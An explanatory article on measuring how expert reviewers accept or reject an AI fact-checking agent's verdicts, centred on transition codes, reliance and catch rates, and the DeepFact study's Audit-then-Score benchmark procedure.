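# When experts accept or reject an AI agent's verdict, and how to measure it

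## What can happen when an expert checks an AI's verdict?

Organisations that use AI to judge whether something is correct often let a human expert make the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has also rated, or a scientist reviews a claim that a fact-checking program has passed. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human–computer interaction have studied this kind of review for decades, often with the same experiment. An expert judges an item alone, sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. If the researchers know the right answer, they can tell whether each change of mind was for the better.

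In older experiments, the AI was a program that returned a label, a number or a ranked list. Some newer experiments use an AI agent, a language model that searches for evidence, reads it and writes its reasons. The agent's *verdict* is its answer on an item, and its *rationale* is the reasons and evidence it gives with that answer.

### One claim in three steps

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had people check sentences from long research reports written by AI systems. One sentence described how the developers of a research agent called DeepResearcher had tested it. According to the sentence, they used the "multi-hop" question sets Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and an AI judge graded the answers. A multi-hop question can be answered only by combining several facts.

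An expert first reads the sentence and answers alone. Huang and colleagues do not publish the experts' initial answers to individual claims, so suppose this expert remembers what Natural Questions contains and answers "unsupported".

The agent's verdict was "supported". Its rationale was that the DeepResearcher paper reports tests on all three question sets and uses a language model as the judge, and both statements are true.

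The expert now has to decide whether to switch to the agent's verdict. The human reviewer in the published case rejected the sentence, because researchers generally treat Natural Questions as a set of single-hop questions, each with a short factual answer. Under the study's rules, one false part is enough to reject the whole sentence. So the expert was right at first and stayed right, even though the agent was wrong.

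The same outcome could have come about another way. An expert might have accepted the sentence at first and noticed the slip only after seeing the three names again in the agent's rationale. Another might have started with the right answer but abandoned it after reading a confidently worded rationale full of true statements.

### The eight transitions

A three-digit code distinguishes these histories. The digits show whether the initial answer, the agent's verdict and the final answer were correct (1) or wrong (0), in that order. The expert who held out against the agent is recorded as 101, the one who noticed the slip late as 001, and the one who gave way as 100. Each record is called a *transition*, and there are eight possible transitions.

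The situations in the table below are invented, but the faulty claims are real test material that Huang and colleagues planted in reports on soil bacteria and language learning. They changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300 in one claim, swapped the findings of two papers in another, and changed a learner's "grit" from one factor among several to the primary one in a third. The correct answer in every row is "unsupported".

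| Code | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right throughout | Expert and agent both reject the figure of one in 300, and the expert leaves it there. |
| 110 | Needless reversal | Both reject the figure, but the expert misreads a source in the rationale and ends up accepting it. |
| 101 | Resisted | The agent accepts the swapped papers, since both concern resistance genes; the expert knows the papers and still rejects the claim. |
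| 100 | Misled | The agent accepts the swapped papers, and the expert, now doubting a correct memory, accepts them too. |
| 011 | Corrected | The expert accepts the claim about grit; the agent finds that motivation and age also mattered, and the expert changes to "unsupported". |
| 010 | Unmoved | The agent finds the same passage, but the expert thinks it a quibble and goes on accepting the claim. |
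| 001 | Recovered | Both accept the claim about grit, until the expert sees the words "among the factors" in a passage that the agent quoted. |
| 000 | Shared error | Both accept the claim about grit, and nothing changes. |

In a yes-or-no task, a needless reversal or a recovery occurs only if the expert changes an answer after seeing that the agent gave the same one. Both should therefore be rare, and Huang and colleagues recorded no case of either.

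The code loses more detail when there are more than two possible answers. If a doctor moves from one wrong diagnosis to another, the code is 0 both before and after. Something similar can happen with claims. The experts in *DeepFact* chose between "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory", but the researchers merged the last two into "unsupported" when they scored fact-checking systems. That scoring does not show a move from "inconclusive" to "contradictory".

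Names for the transitions vary across the literature. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three digits but calls a 011 "beneficial over-reliance", which is confusing if you take over-reliance to be a mistake. It also pairs most transitions with a bias that makes them more likely, such as automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically) for a 100. The digits don't identify the cause, since an expert can follow a wrong verdict out of blind deference or after weighing the evidence carefully and misjudging it.

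### Why accuracy and agreement are not enough

Most organisations that give a person the final say over an AI's output will know how often the final answers are right and how often they match the AI's. They can't tell from either number whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

Take two imaginary experts, A and B, who review the same 100 claims with an agent that is right on 80 of them.

| Transition | Expert A | Expert B |
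|---|---|---|
| 111 (right throughout) | 78 | 48 |
| 011 (corrected) | 0 | 30 |
| 010 (unmoved) | 2 | 2 |
| 101 (resisted) | 7 | 7 |
| 100 (misled) | 0 | 13 |
| 000 (shared error) | 13 | 0 |

Both experts finish with 85 correct answers and agree with the agent on 91 claims. A had 85 right before seeing any verdict and never changed an answer. B started with 68 right, then corrected 30 wrong answers and abandoned 13 right ones after seeing the agent's verdicts. Without the agent, A would still get 85 right but B would get only 68, so B is the one at risk if the agent gets worse.

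Campagner and colleagues make this objection to a family of common measures that compare only the user's final answer with the AI's advice. They argue that these measures capture only agreement, because the user may have held that answer all along. They applied their own measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians and the AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but the "influence index", which measures how much closer the clinicians' answers came to the AI's after they saw its advice, was no higher than 0.27 in any study.

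Some researchers instead measure how often an expert who first disagreed with the AI switches to its answer. This isolates persuasion, but it counts good and bad switches together. B's 43 switches out of 52 disagreements include 30 corrections and 13 errors. A researcher needs all three digits to tell them apart.

*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong verdict, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the two terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Both terms describe what a person does, whereas trust is an attitude. By this definition, A and B over-rely equally because each accepted 13 wrong verdicts, although only B was persuaded to accept any of them.

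*Complementarity* means that the expert and the agent together are more accurate than either alone. B and the agent achieve it because they score 85 together, while B scores 68 alone and the agent scores 80, but A and the agent do not, because A scores 85 without help. Complementarity is a standard argument in medicine for pairing doctors with AI, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the idea behind using AI as decision support.

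All of this requires knowing the right answers, but nobody knows them in real work, which is why the expert is there. Researchers therefore hide *known-answer items* among the real ones. These have an established answer but look like the rest of the batch. Huang and colleagues call theirs "micro-golds" and made most of them by planting an error in a genuine sentence, so they only had to confirm that the change made the sentence false. The method takes little work, but it measures how experts handle planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the errors AI systems make on their own.

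### When the adviser gives reasons

Rosbach and colleagues asked trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. A percentage alone gives a pathologist little to examine. The pathologist can look at the image again or consider how reliable the program seems, and then decide how much weight to give its estimate.

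The agent that Huang and colleagues built gives an expert much more material to check. It reads the whole report for context, writes search queries, collects documents through Google and summarises them. It then asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out, and starts another round if the evidence still seems insufficient. Finally, it returns a verdict with a rationale based on the documents, and an expert who disagrees can open the sources.

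How much that helps depends on where the error lies. Anyone who knew the three question sets could see the mistake about Natural Questions. Another published case was harder to catch. A report stated that some researchers propose training dedicated "reward models", which learn to predict human preferences, to evaluate long texts. The agent marked this as supported and pointed to the cited paper, which did credit an earlier work with proposing such a model. The human reviewer checked the earlier work and found that it had used existing language models as judges and had not trained a reward model. An expert who stopped at the cited paper would have found that the agent had read it accurately, and would probably have accepted the verdict.

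Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident prose as everything else, and that citations and structure make their answers seem more authoritative. Experts may therefore find a rationale written this way harder to resist than a bare label. Direct evidence is thin, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the idea as a plausible concern that none of the studies it covers had tested directly.

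Written reasons make the coding harder too, because the middle digit records only whether the verdict was right. An agent can reach the right verdict through a bad argument, and an expert who accepts it still counts as corrected. The verdict can also be wrong while a passage in the rationale leads the expert to the right answer, as in the 001 row of the table. A classifier that returns only a label can hardly cause this, except by prompting the expert to look again.

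### Where the method comes from

The three-step design comes from psychology research on how people take advice. It is usually called the judge-advisor system, after *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives another from an adviser and then settles on a final figure. Researchers commonly summarise the outcome as the "weight of advice", the share of the distance to the adviser's figure that the judge moves. A judge who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the research that Rosbach and colleagues summarise, people move about 30% of the way on average, although general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. The measure suits numbers better than verdicts, and it gives the same score for moving halfway towards a bad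 figure as for moving halfway towards a good one.

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested whether participants were more likely to list the correct diagnosis after consulting a diagnostic program. The 216 participants, from three American academic medical centres, were split equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each worked through nine difficult cases drawn from real patients, first alone and then with ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference, programs that turn a patient's findings into a ranked list of possible diseases. Participants' own lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it.

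That modest gain was the net result of correct diagnoses gained and lost after consulting the programs. In 232 cases (12.0%), the correct diagnosis appeared only after the consultation. Friedman and colleagues called these "positive consultations". In about half as many cases, 117 (6.0%), the correct diagnosis was present before the consultation but not after it. They called these "negative consultations". Students gained the most. For the 144 qualified doctors alone, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8%, according to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial that used the study as a comparison.

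Such losses are not inevitable. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* describes a before-and-after experiment with another diagnostic program, ISABEL. Participants added at least one important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes and deleted no clinically significant diagnoses, though they did drop some important tests from their plans.

The most often repeated figure from this period is that negative consultations run at 6 to 11% across medical specialties, which Rosbach and colleagues take from a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues use the term only for cases where wrong advice overturned a correct judgement (100). Friedman and colleagues defined it by the doctor's answers before and after the consultation, so it also covers cases where the doctor abandoned a correct judgement despite correct advice (110). The 6.0% in the 1999 study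 is also a share of all cases, including those where participants did not start with the right diagnosis. They had the right diagnosis at the start in only 764 cases and lost it in 117 of those, or 15%, which is about two and a half times the 6.0% figure.

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) added the missing middle digit, which records whether the machine was right. They sorted the combinations of human judgement and AI advice into "reliance patterns" and tried them out on four medical case studies. They wanted to separate a machine's harmful influence, which they identified with automation bias, from its useful influence, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their patterns are the eight transitions in the table above, and Huang and colleagues use the same eight for experts who audit a fact-checking agent.

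## What did experts do when they audited a fact-checking agent?

Huang and colleagues wanted to build a benchmark of claims with agreed labels, which developers could use to score the verdicts of fact-checking agents. Experts usually label the claims from specialist research reports, so the team first tested how accurate experts are. They then asked the same experts to review their answers alongside an agent's verdicts, and recorded what changed.

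### The experts and their claims

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as first author and reviewed papers in their field. The team chose students over senior academics because faculty members in pilot work had often missed fine details despite their broader knowledge. The paper does not give the number of experts, but each checked three of the 15 reports in the test set, which implies five people.

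Each expert wrote six research questions on topics they had published on or knew well. Three AI research systems (OpenAI's, Google's and one called OpenDeepResearch) each wrote two reports answering them. The expert then picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. A close match between expert and topic matters. In the pilot, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more errors when checking a report about models that look up documents before answering, even though both topics belong to language-model research.

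A single report can contain hundreds of checkable sentences, so the researchers sampled about 40 from each. They favoured sentences that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. That checker combined the SmolAgents framework with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, and the experts later audited the same combination as their first agent. The sample therefore probably contained a larger share of claims that this agent would dispute than an ordinary report does.

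Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were known-answer items. The researchers planted errors in 120 of them, based on a list of mistakes they had seen in real AI-written reports. The other 23 were narrow, true claims with citations. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each claim.

The experts knew their batches contained hidden tests, which they had to pass to receive full pay, averaging about $30 an hour. About a month after the study, the researchers revealed the known-answer items and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with the set answer on 142 of the 143 items (99.3%).

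Working alone, the experts had judged only 87 of these 143 items correctly (60.8%). Of their 56 mistakes, at most 23 were rejections of true claims, so they accepted at least 33 planted errors. They had reported high confidence in their answers. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to the task, because tracing one difficult claim through several sources can take hours, and attention visibly declined over long sessions in the pilot.

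### How Audit-then-Score works

The researchers call their procedure *Audit-then-Score*. It treats the experts' labels as a first draft, which an agent can challenge.

1. Experts label every claim and give a reason for each label. These labels and reasons form version 0 of the benchmark.
2. An agent checks every claim and returns a verdict with a rationale.
3. If the agent's verdict matches the current label, the label stands and nobody reviews it in that round.
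4. If the verdict differs, an auditor compares the agent's rationale with the reason on file. The auditor accepts the agent's verdict if its rationale offers better evidence or a more coherent argument.
5. Each accepted verdict replaces the old label, and its rationale replaces the old reason. The result is the next version of the benchmark.
6. The researchers score the agent by the share of its verdicts that match the new labels.

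Let *y*(*t*) be a claim's label in version *t*, and let *a* be the agent's verdict. Then *y*(*t*+1) = *a* if the auditor accepts a challenge, and *y*(*t*+1) = *y*(*t*) otherwise.

Ordinary benchmarking scores the agent against version *t* without an audit, so the agent loses a point whenever it is right and the expert was wrong. Audit-then-Score removes that penalty, but it lets an agent gain a point by persuading an auditor to accept a false verdict. The known-answer items offer some protection because their answers do not depend on the audit.

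The experts audited three agents in turn. Round 1 used SmolAgents, a general-purpose framework in which a main agent can have a second agent search the web. Round 2 used DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checking agent, with GPT-4.1, and round 3 used the same agent with the newer GPT-5. Nobody told the experts how good each agent was. They knew only that the agents' verdicts and their own answers both contained errors.

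Only round 1 compares an expert's unaided answer with an agent's verdict, because from round 2 onwards the expert may have taken the challenged label from an earlier agent.

### Accuracy and workload

The experts' accuracy on the known-answer items rose in every round, while the number of claims they had to review fell. The counts of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

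| Round | Agent audited | Correct, of 143 | Accuracy | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 115 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 122 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 130 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement, 28 of 43 items, came in the first audit round. The later gains are small enough that a few unusual reports could have produced them. To check this, the researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 15 reports at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference between rounds 2 and 3, and repeated this 20,000 times. They drew whole reports because claims from the same report are not independent.

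Accuracy was 4.9 points higher in round 3 than in round 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. (The table implies a gain of 5.6 points. The difference arises because the paper elsewhere rounds second-round accuracy to 0.86, which would mean 123 correct answers, one more than the table implies.) The interval excludes zero, so the gain does not seem to depend on a few reports. The interval is less informative about how other experts would do, because each expert checked three reports and the bootstrap treats those three as independent. If there were only five experts, one unusually careful or credulous person could shift the results considerably.

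The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time, including the work of in-house staff who labelled a separate set of computer-science reports. On the test set, the three audit rounds together took about half as long as the unaided round (round 0), partly because there were fewer claims to review and partly because each claim took less time. Based on each round's share of the time and its number of claims, a claim took a little over half as long in round 1 as in round 0, and about 30% as long in rounds 2 and 3.

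*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science article, offers a possible explanation for why the experts did better as auditors. Amazon employs most of the team. An expert who starts from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. That could also explain some of the increase in speed, but not all of it, because the experts were already comparing two cases in round 1 and the time per claim still fell by almost half in round 2. Huang and colleagues also point to growing familiarity with the reports, the claims and the evidence.

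### Auditing fewer disagreements, or changing fewer labels

An organisation might not be able to afford an expert review of every disagreement. To estimate the effect of fewer audits, the researchers replayed the study, sending only a random share of the disagreements to audit in each round and leaving the other labels unchanged.

| Share of disagreements audited | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
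| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing 75% of the disagreements brought final accuracy within 1.4 points, or two items, of a full audit. The early gap narrows because a wrong label that escapes review in one round can come up again if the next agent also disputes it. With only a quarter of the disagreements audited, accuracy was still well below that of a full audit after three rounds.

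The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each equals a whole number of items out of 143, which suggests one random draw per setting rather than an average over many. Full auditing gained 28 items in round 1, so auditing 75% should have gained about 21. In the replay it gained 18, but another draw could easily have given a different number.

Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if both the human auditor and an agent auditor approved. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.88 in round 2 and fell from 0.909 to 0.902 in round 3. They suggest that a stricter rule filters out some bad revisions and blocks some good ones. But the rule gained only about three items in round 2 and lost one in round 3, so the test gives little reason to prefer either policy.

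### What the experts did with each verdict

The paper gives the transitions as percentages, and the counts below are reconstructed from them. Each percentage fits only one whole number, because one item is 0.7% of the 143 items.

| Transition | Name | Published share | Reconstructed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right throughout | 44.8% | 64 |
| 110 | Needless reversal | 0.0% | 0 |
| 101 | Resisted | 13.3% | 19 |
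| 100 | Misled | 2.8% | 4 |
| 011 | Corrected | 22.4% | 32 |
| 010 | Unmoved | 5.6% | 8 |
| 001 | Recovered | 0.0% | 0 |
| 000 | Shared error | 11.2% | 16 |

Huang and colleagues do not state which round the table describes, but its totals match round 1. The rows that begin with 1 add up to 87 correct initial answers (60.8%), and those that end with 1 add up to 115 correct final answers (80.4%).

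The experts and the agent disagreed on 63 items. The experts switched to the agent's verdict on 36 of these, which corrected 32 wrong answers and replaced four correct ones with wrong ones. They kept their own answer on the other 27, and were right on 19 and wrong on eight.

The researchers take the many 011 and 101 transitions as evidence that the experts actively evaluated the agent's arguments. The pattern rules out the simplest alternatives, since an expert who always deferred to the agent would have no 101s and one who ignored it would have no 011s. It does not prove that the experts weighed the evidence well, partly because 120 of the 143 items were false, so choosing "unsupported" when in doubt would also have often led to the correct verdict.

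The two empty rows are less informative than they look, because the written procedure sends a claim to the auditor only if the agent disputes the current label. If the expert and the agent both accept a planted error, nobody reopens the claim, so a 001 cannot occur. A 110 is likewise impossible if both give exactly the same correct answer.

The two outcomes with zero counts were still possible in limited cases, because the experts and agents chose from three labels while the table counts only right and wrong. Suppose the expert marks a planted error "inconclusive" and the agent marks it "contradictory". Both count as correct, but the claim goes to audit because the labels differ, and the expert could in principle end up accepting it. A 001 could arise similarly if the expert and the agent rejected a true claim under different labels. The procedure therefore accounts for at least part of the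 two zeros, and the table cannot show how often experts would reverse or recover an answer if they reviewed every verdict.

Because of the same rule, the experts made no new decision in that round on most, and perhaps all, of the items in the 111 and 000 rows, which hold 80 of the 143 items. The 16 shared errors are more worrying, because agreement kept them out of the audit and made them look settled.

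### How much of the gain came from the experts?

The table also shows that the first agent alone was right on 104 of the 143 items (72.7%), compared with 87 for the experts. If the experts had accepted every verdict, they would have gained 17 items, but they gained 28. Their own judgment added the other 11, because they rejected 19 wrong verdicts and only eight correct ones.

This complicates Huang and colleagues' conclusion, in the July 2026 conference version, that experts are "better auditors than one-shot labelers". The experts did score higher as auditors, but anyone could have achieved a good part of that improvement by copying a more accurate agent.

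The credit for rounds 2 and 3 is harder to divide. An expert who chose correctly in all 63 disagreements in round 1 would have finished with 127 correct answers, because the 16 shared errors could not be corrected in that round. The experts had 130 correct answers after round 3, so at least three shared errors must have been corrected later. Under the written rules, that could happen only if a new agent challenged them.

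The other 12 items of the later gain could have come from either source. The experts had misjudged exactly 12 disagreements in round 1, rejecting eight correct verdicts and accepting four wrong ones. They may have corrected some of these when a later agent presented a better case. New agents may also have exposed more of the shared errors. The paper has no transition table for rounds 2 and 3 to show how much each source contributed.

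The later agents' accuracy on the known-answer items would help show how much the experts added. They added nothing to the final accuracy if DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 scored about 91% alone, but a great deal if it scored 80%. The paper shows these accuracies in a bar chart without printing the values.

The paper does give the three agents' accuracy on the whole test set, measured against the final labels: 68.8% for SmolAgents, 83.4% for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Stronger agents therefore probably drove much of the later improvement. We can't tell how much from these figures, because most of the 621 claims are not known-answer items and some of the final labels are verdicts that the experts accepted from these same agents.

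### When experts did not know which answer was the agent's

In the main study, the experts always knew which verdict came from the agent. In smaller checks on two older datasets, the team hid this information and looked at claims where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the published label.

SciFact is a set of scientific claims with labels and supporting passages from paper abstracts. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of the 188 labels tested. In 12 of these, the dataset's own passage did not justify its label. For the other 17, experts compared two rationales, each with an abstract, without knowing which came from the dataset and which from the agent. They preferred the dataset's rationale on six and the agent's on four, and could not decide on seven.

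The result was very different for ExpertQA, a collection of language-model answers that specialists had rated sentence by sentence. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 ratings. The researchers set aside 14 of those sentences because they made no checkable claim, and drew 30 from the remaining 76. Experts relabelled the 30 without seeing the original ratings or the agent's verdicts, and their labels matched the agent's on 28.

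ExpertQA gives no reasons for its ratings, so the experts had no opposing argument to weigh. They could also use search engines and language models, so they may have relied on tools with much the same strengths and weaknesses as the agent. The SciFact check is closer to an audit because both sides gave an argument, and there the agent had no advantage. Ten decided cases are weak evidence about experts in general, but they give no sign that experts find an agent's rationale more persuasive when they don't know who wrote it.

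### Replacing the expert auditor with an agent

Huang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could do the auditing. Each of the three agents first checked the known-answer items alone. It then audited each of the other two agents, for six pairings in total, and reached a final verdict by choosing between its own earlier output and the other agent's.

In all six, accuracy after the audit was higher than the audited agent had achieved alone, whether a weaker agent audited a stronger one or the reverse. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audited each other, accuracy was also higher than either version had achieved alone.

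It made little difference which agent in a pair did the auditing. SmolAgents auditing DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 was about as accurate as DeepFact-Eval auditing SmolAgents. The researchers infer that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill. An auditor can combine what two agents have already found, but better labels eventually require an agent that finds new evidence. The design supports this inference because both auditors in a pair choose between the same two outputs, and neither can easily correct an error that appears in both.

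The test does not show whether an agent can replace the expert. The agent auditor chose between two machine-written cases, while the experts in round 1 compared an agent's case with their own. All three agents also ran on OpenAI models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. An audit that begins with a disagreement will miss mistakes the agents share, but a human expert might disagree with the agents and so trigger an audit.

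The team nevertheless plans to hand most future audits to agents. A new round will begin only when an agent beats the current benchmark on the known-answer items. Experts will still do periodic checks. They will also re-audit the benchmark once accumulated changes affect more than 5% of its verdicts, in case the labels have gradually come to reflect the tendencies of the agents that revise them.

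## Which numbers should be computed from the transitions?

The eight counts from the first audit round are enough to calculate most of the measures researchers use for yes-or-no verdicts. In the formulas below, each code stands for the number of items with that transition, so 011 means 32 and 101 means 19. The last column gives 95% intervals, which are explained later in this section.

| Measure | Formula | Result in *DeepFact* | 95% interval |
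|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | (111 + 011 + 100 + 000) / all items | 116/143 = 81% | 74–87% |
| Switch fraction | (011 + 100) / (011 + 010 + 101 + 100) | 36/63 = 57% | 45–69% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (011 + 101) / (011 + 010 + 101 + 100) | 51/63 = 81% | 70–89% |
| Correction rate | 011 / (011 + 010) | 32/40 = 80% | 65–89% |
| Resistance rate | 101 / (101 + 100) | 19/23 = 83% | 63–93% |
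| Catch rate | (101 + 001) / (101 + 100 + 001 + 000) | 19/39 = 49% | 34–64% |
| Wrongful override rate | (110 + 010) / (111 + 110 + 011 + 010) | 8/104 = 8% | 4–14% |

The last four rates are worth reporting every time, together with the eight counts. The first three are common in the literature but omit more information than they provide.

The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the agent's verdict. It was 81%, but this may overstate how heavily the experts relied on the agent, because they had already given the same answer on 80 of the 143 items (56%) before they saw its verdicts.

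The *switch fraction* and *accuracy after initial disagreement* leave those 80 items out. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the expert moved to the agent's answer. Accuracy after initial disagreement is the share in which the expert ended up right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both in an experiment with 249 crowd workers who answered logic questions. Like *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it measured appropriate reliance only on disagreements, because agreement alone is not evidence of reliance.

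*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed people advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a pre-study, none of the ten students had changed an answer that the advice agreed with. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the empty 110 and 001 rows in *DeepFact*.

The *correction rate* is computed over the 40 disagreements where the expert was wrong and the agent right, and the *resistance rate* over the 23 where the expert was right and the agent wrong. The *misled rate* is one minus the resistance rate, here 4/23, or 17%. Most papers call the correction rate *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and the resistance rate *relative self-reliance* (RSR), names that Campagner and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Schemmer and colleagues.

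When a question has more than two possible answers, the expert and the agent can disagree and both be wrong. Such an item counts towards the switch fraction but not towards the correction rate or the resistance rate.

### Why experts resisted 83% of wrong verdicts but caught only 49%

The resistance rate and the *catch rate* both describe what happens when the agent is wrong, but they can differ widely. In *DeepFact*, the agent was wrong on 39 items. Its verdict contradicted a correct expert answer on 23 of them, and the experts kept their answer on 19, a resistance rate of 83%. On the other 16 items, the experts had made the same mistake as the agent. The resistance rate leaves those items out, but the catch rate counts them as failures and is therefore only 49% (19 of 39).

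The connection between the two rates is simple if nobody recovers from a shared error:

catch rate = (share of the agent's errors that the expert had judged correctly alone) × (resistance rate)

For these experts, that is 23/39 × 19/23 = 59% × 83% = 49%. The first factor lowered the result more than the second. Even if the experts had never given way to a wrong verdict, they would have caught only 59%.

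The counts give little sign that the experts and the agent tended to get the same items wrong, for example because both found the same kinds of planted error hard to notice. Alone, the experts were right on 59% of the items that the agent got wrong and on 62% of those it got right (64 of 104). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the agent's, about 15 shared errors would be expected, and there were 16. The catch rate was low mainly because the experts were often wrong on their own. With the same resistance rate, experts who were right 90% of the time alone would catch about 74% of the agent's errors, provided that their remaining mistakes were also unrelated to the agent's.

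The catch rate also depends on the audit procedure, and Huang and colleagues gave the experts almost no chance to catch a shared error. Requiring them to review every verdict might have raised the rate, though the pre-study with the ten students suggests that people seldom reconsider an answer the AI has just confirmed.

The resistance rate is the better measure of how an expert handles a wrong argument. But an organisation that wants to know how many of the agent's errors will get past its reviewers needs the catch rate, and a high resistance rate could badly mislead it.

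A reviewer could get a perfect catch rate in a yes-or-no task by reversing every verdict, so the catch rate needs to be paired with the *wrongful override rate*, the share of the agent's correct verdicts that end in a wrong final answer. Here it was 8%, and all eight cases were 010s, where the expert started out wrong and stayed wrong.

Together with the agent's accuracy, these two rates determine the final accuracy:

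final accuracy = (agent's accuracy) × (1 − wrongful override rate) + (1 − agent's accuracy) × (catch rate)

In *DeepFact*, this gives 0.727 × 0.923 + 0.273 × 0.487 = 0.804, the 80.4% that the experts achieved. An organisation can use the same formula to estimate how a better or worse agent would change its results, but only roughly, because a different agent's errors may be easier or harder to catch.

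A catch can also be either rejecting a false claim that the agent accepted or accepting a true claim that the agent rejected. Someone worried about false statements being published cares mostly about the first kind. The published transition table combines true and false claims, so it does not give a separate rate for each kind of catch. Future studies should publish one table for true claims and another for false claims.

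### Two reviewers with the same accuracy

The two imaginary experts in the first section differed in how often they were right before they saw a verdict. The next two, C and D, start from the same position. Each reviews 100 claims with an agent that is right on 70 of them. Working alone, each expert is also right on 70 and disagrees with the agent on 40. The agent is right on 20 of those 40.

| Transition | Expert C | Expert D |
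|---|---|---|
| 111 (right throughout) | 50 | 50 |
| 011 (corrected) | 4 | 18 |
| 010 (unmoved) | 16 | 2 |
| 101 (resisted) | 18 | 4 |
| 100 (misled) | 2 | 16 |
| 000 (shared error) | 10 | 10 |

C and D both finish with 72 correct answers, and both are correct in 22 of the 40 cases of initial disagreement. The other rates show that C hardly ever defers to the agent and D nearly always does.

| Measure | Expert C | Expert D |
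|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 55% | 55% |
| Switch fraction | 15% | 85% |
| Correction rate | 20% | 90% |
| Resistance rate | 90% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 13% |
| Wrongful override rate | 23% | 3% |

They tie only because the agent is right in half of the disagreements. If a new version were right in 30 of the 40 and both experts kept their habits, D would get 29 right and C only 15. If it were right in just 10, the scores would be reversed.

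### Separating judgement from willingness to switch

C and D are equally bad at telling a good verdict from a bad one, and differ only in how readily they switch. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, has one number for the ability to tell good verdicts from bad and another for the readiness to switch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the theory to score people who check an AI's work. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to disagreements between a person and an AI.

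In the model, verdicts that contradict the expert vary in how convincing they seem. Correct verdicts seem more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The expert switches whenever a verdict seems convincing enough to pass a threshold. Switching to a correct verdict is a *hit* and switching to a wrong one is a *false alarm*, so the hit rate *H* is the correction rate and the false-alarm rate *F* is the misled rate.

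The distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold is the *criterion*, *c*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d*′ of zero means the expert switches equally often to right and wrong verdicts. A positive *c* means the expert is generally reluctant to switch, and a negative *c* means the expert switches readily.

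C and D both have a *d*′ of 0.44. Their criteria are +1.06 and −1.06.

For the experts in *DeepFact*, *H* is 80% and *F* is 17%, so *d*′ = 0.84 + 0.94, or about 1.8. The criterion is 0.05, which is almost neutral. When they disagreed with the agent, the experts were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and had no strong general tendency to accept or reject its verdicts.

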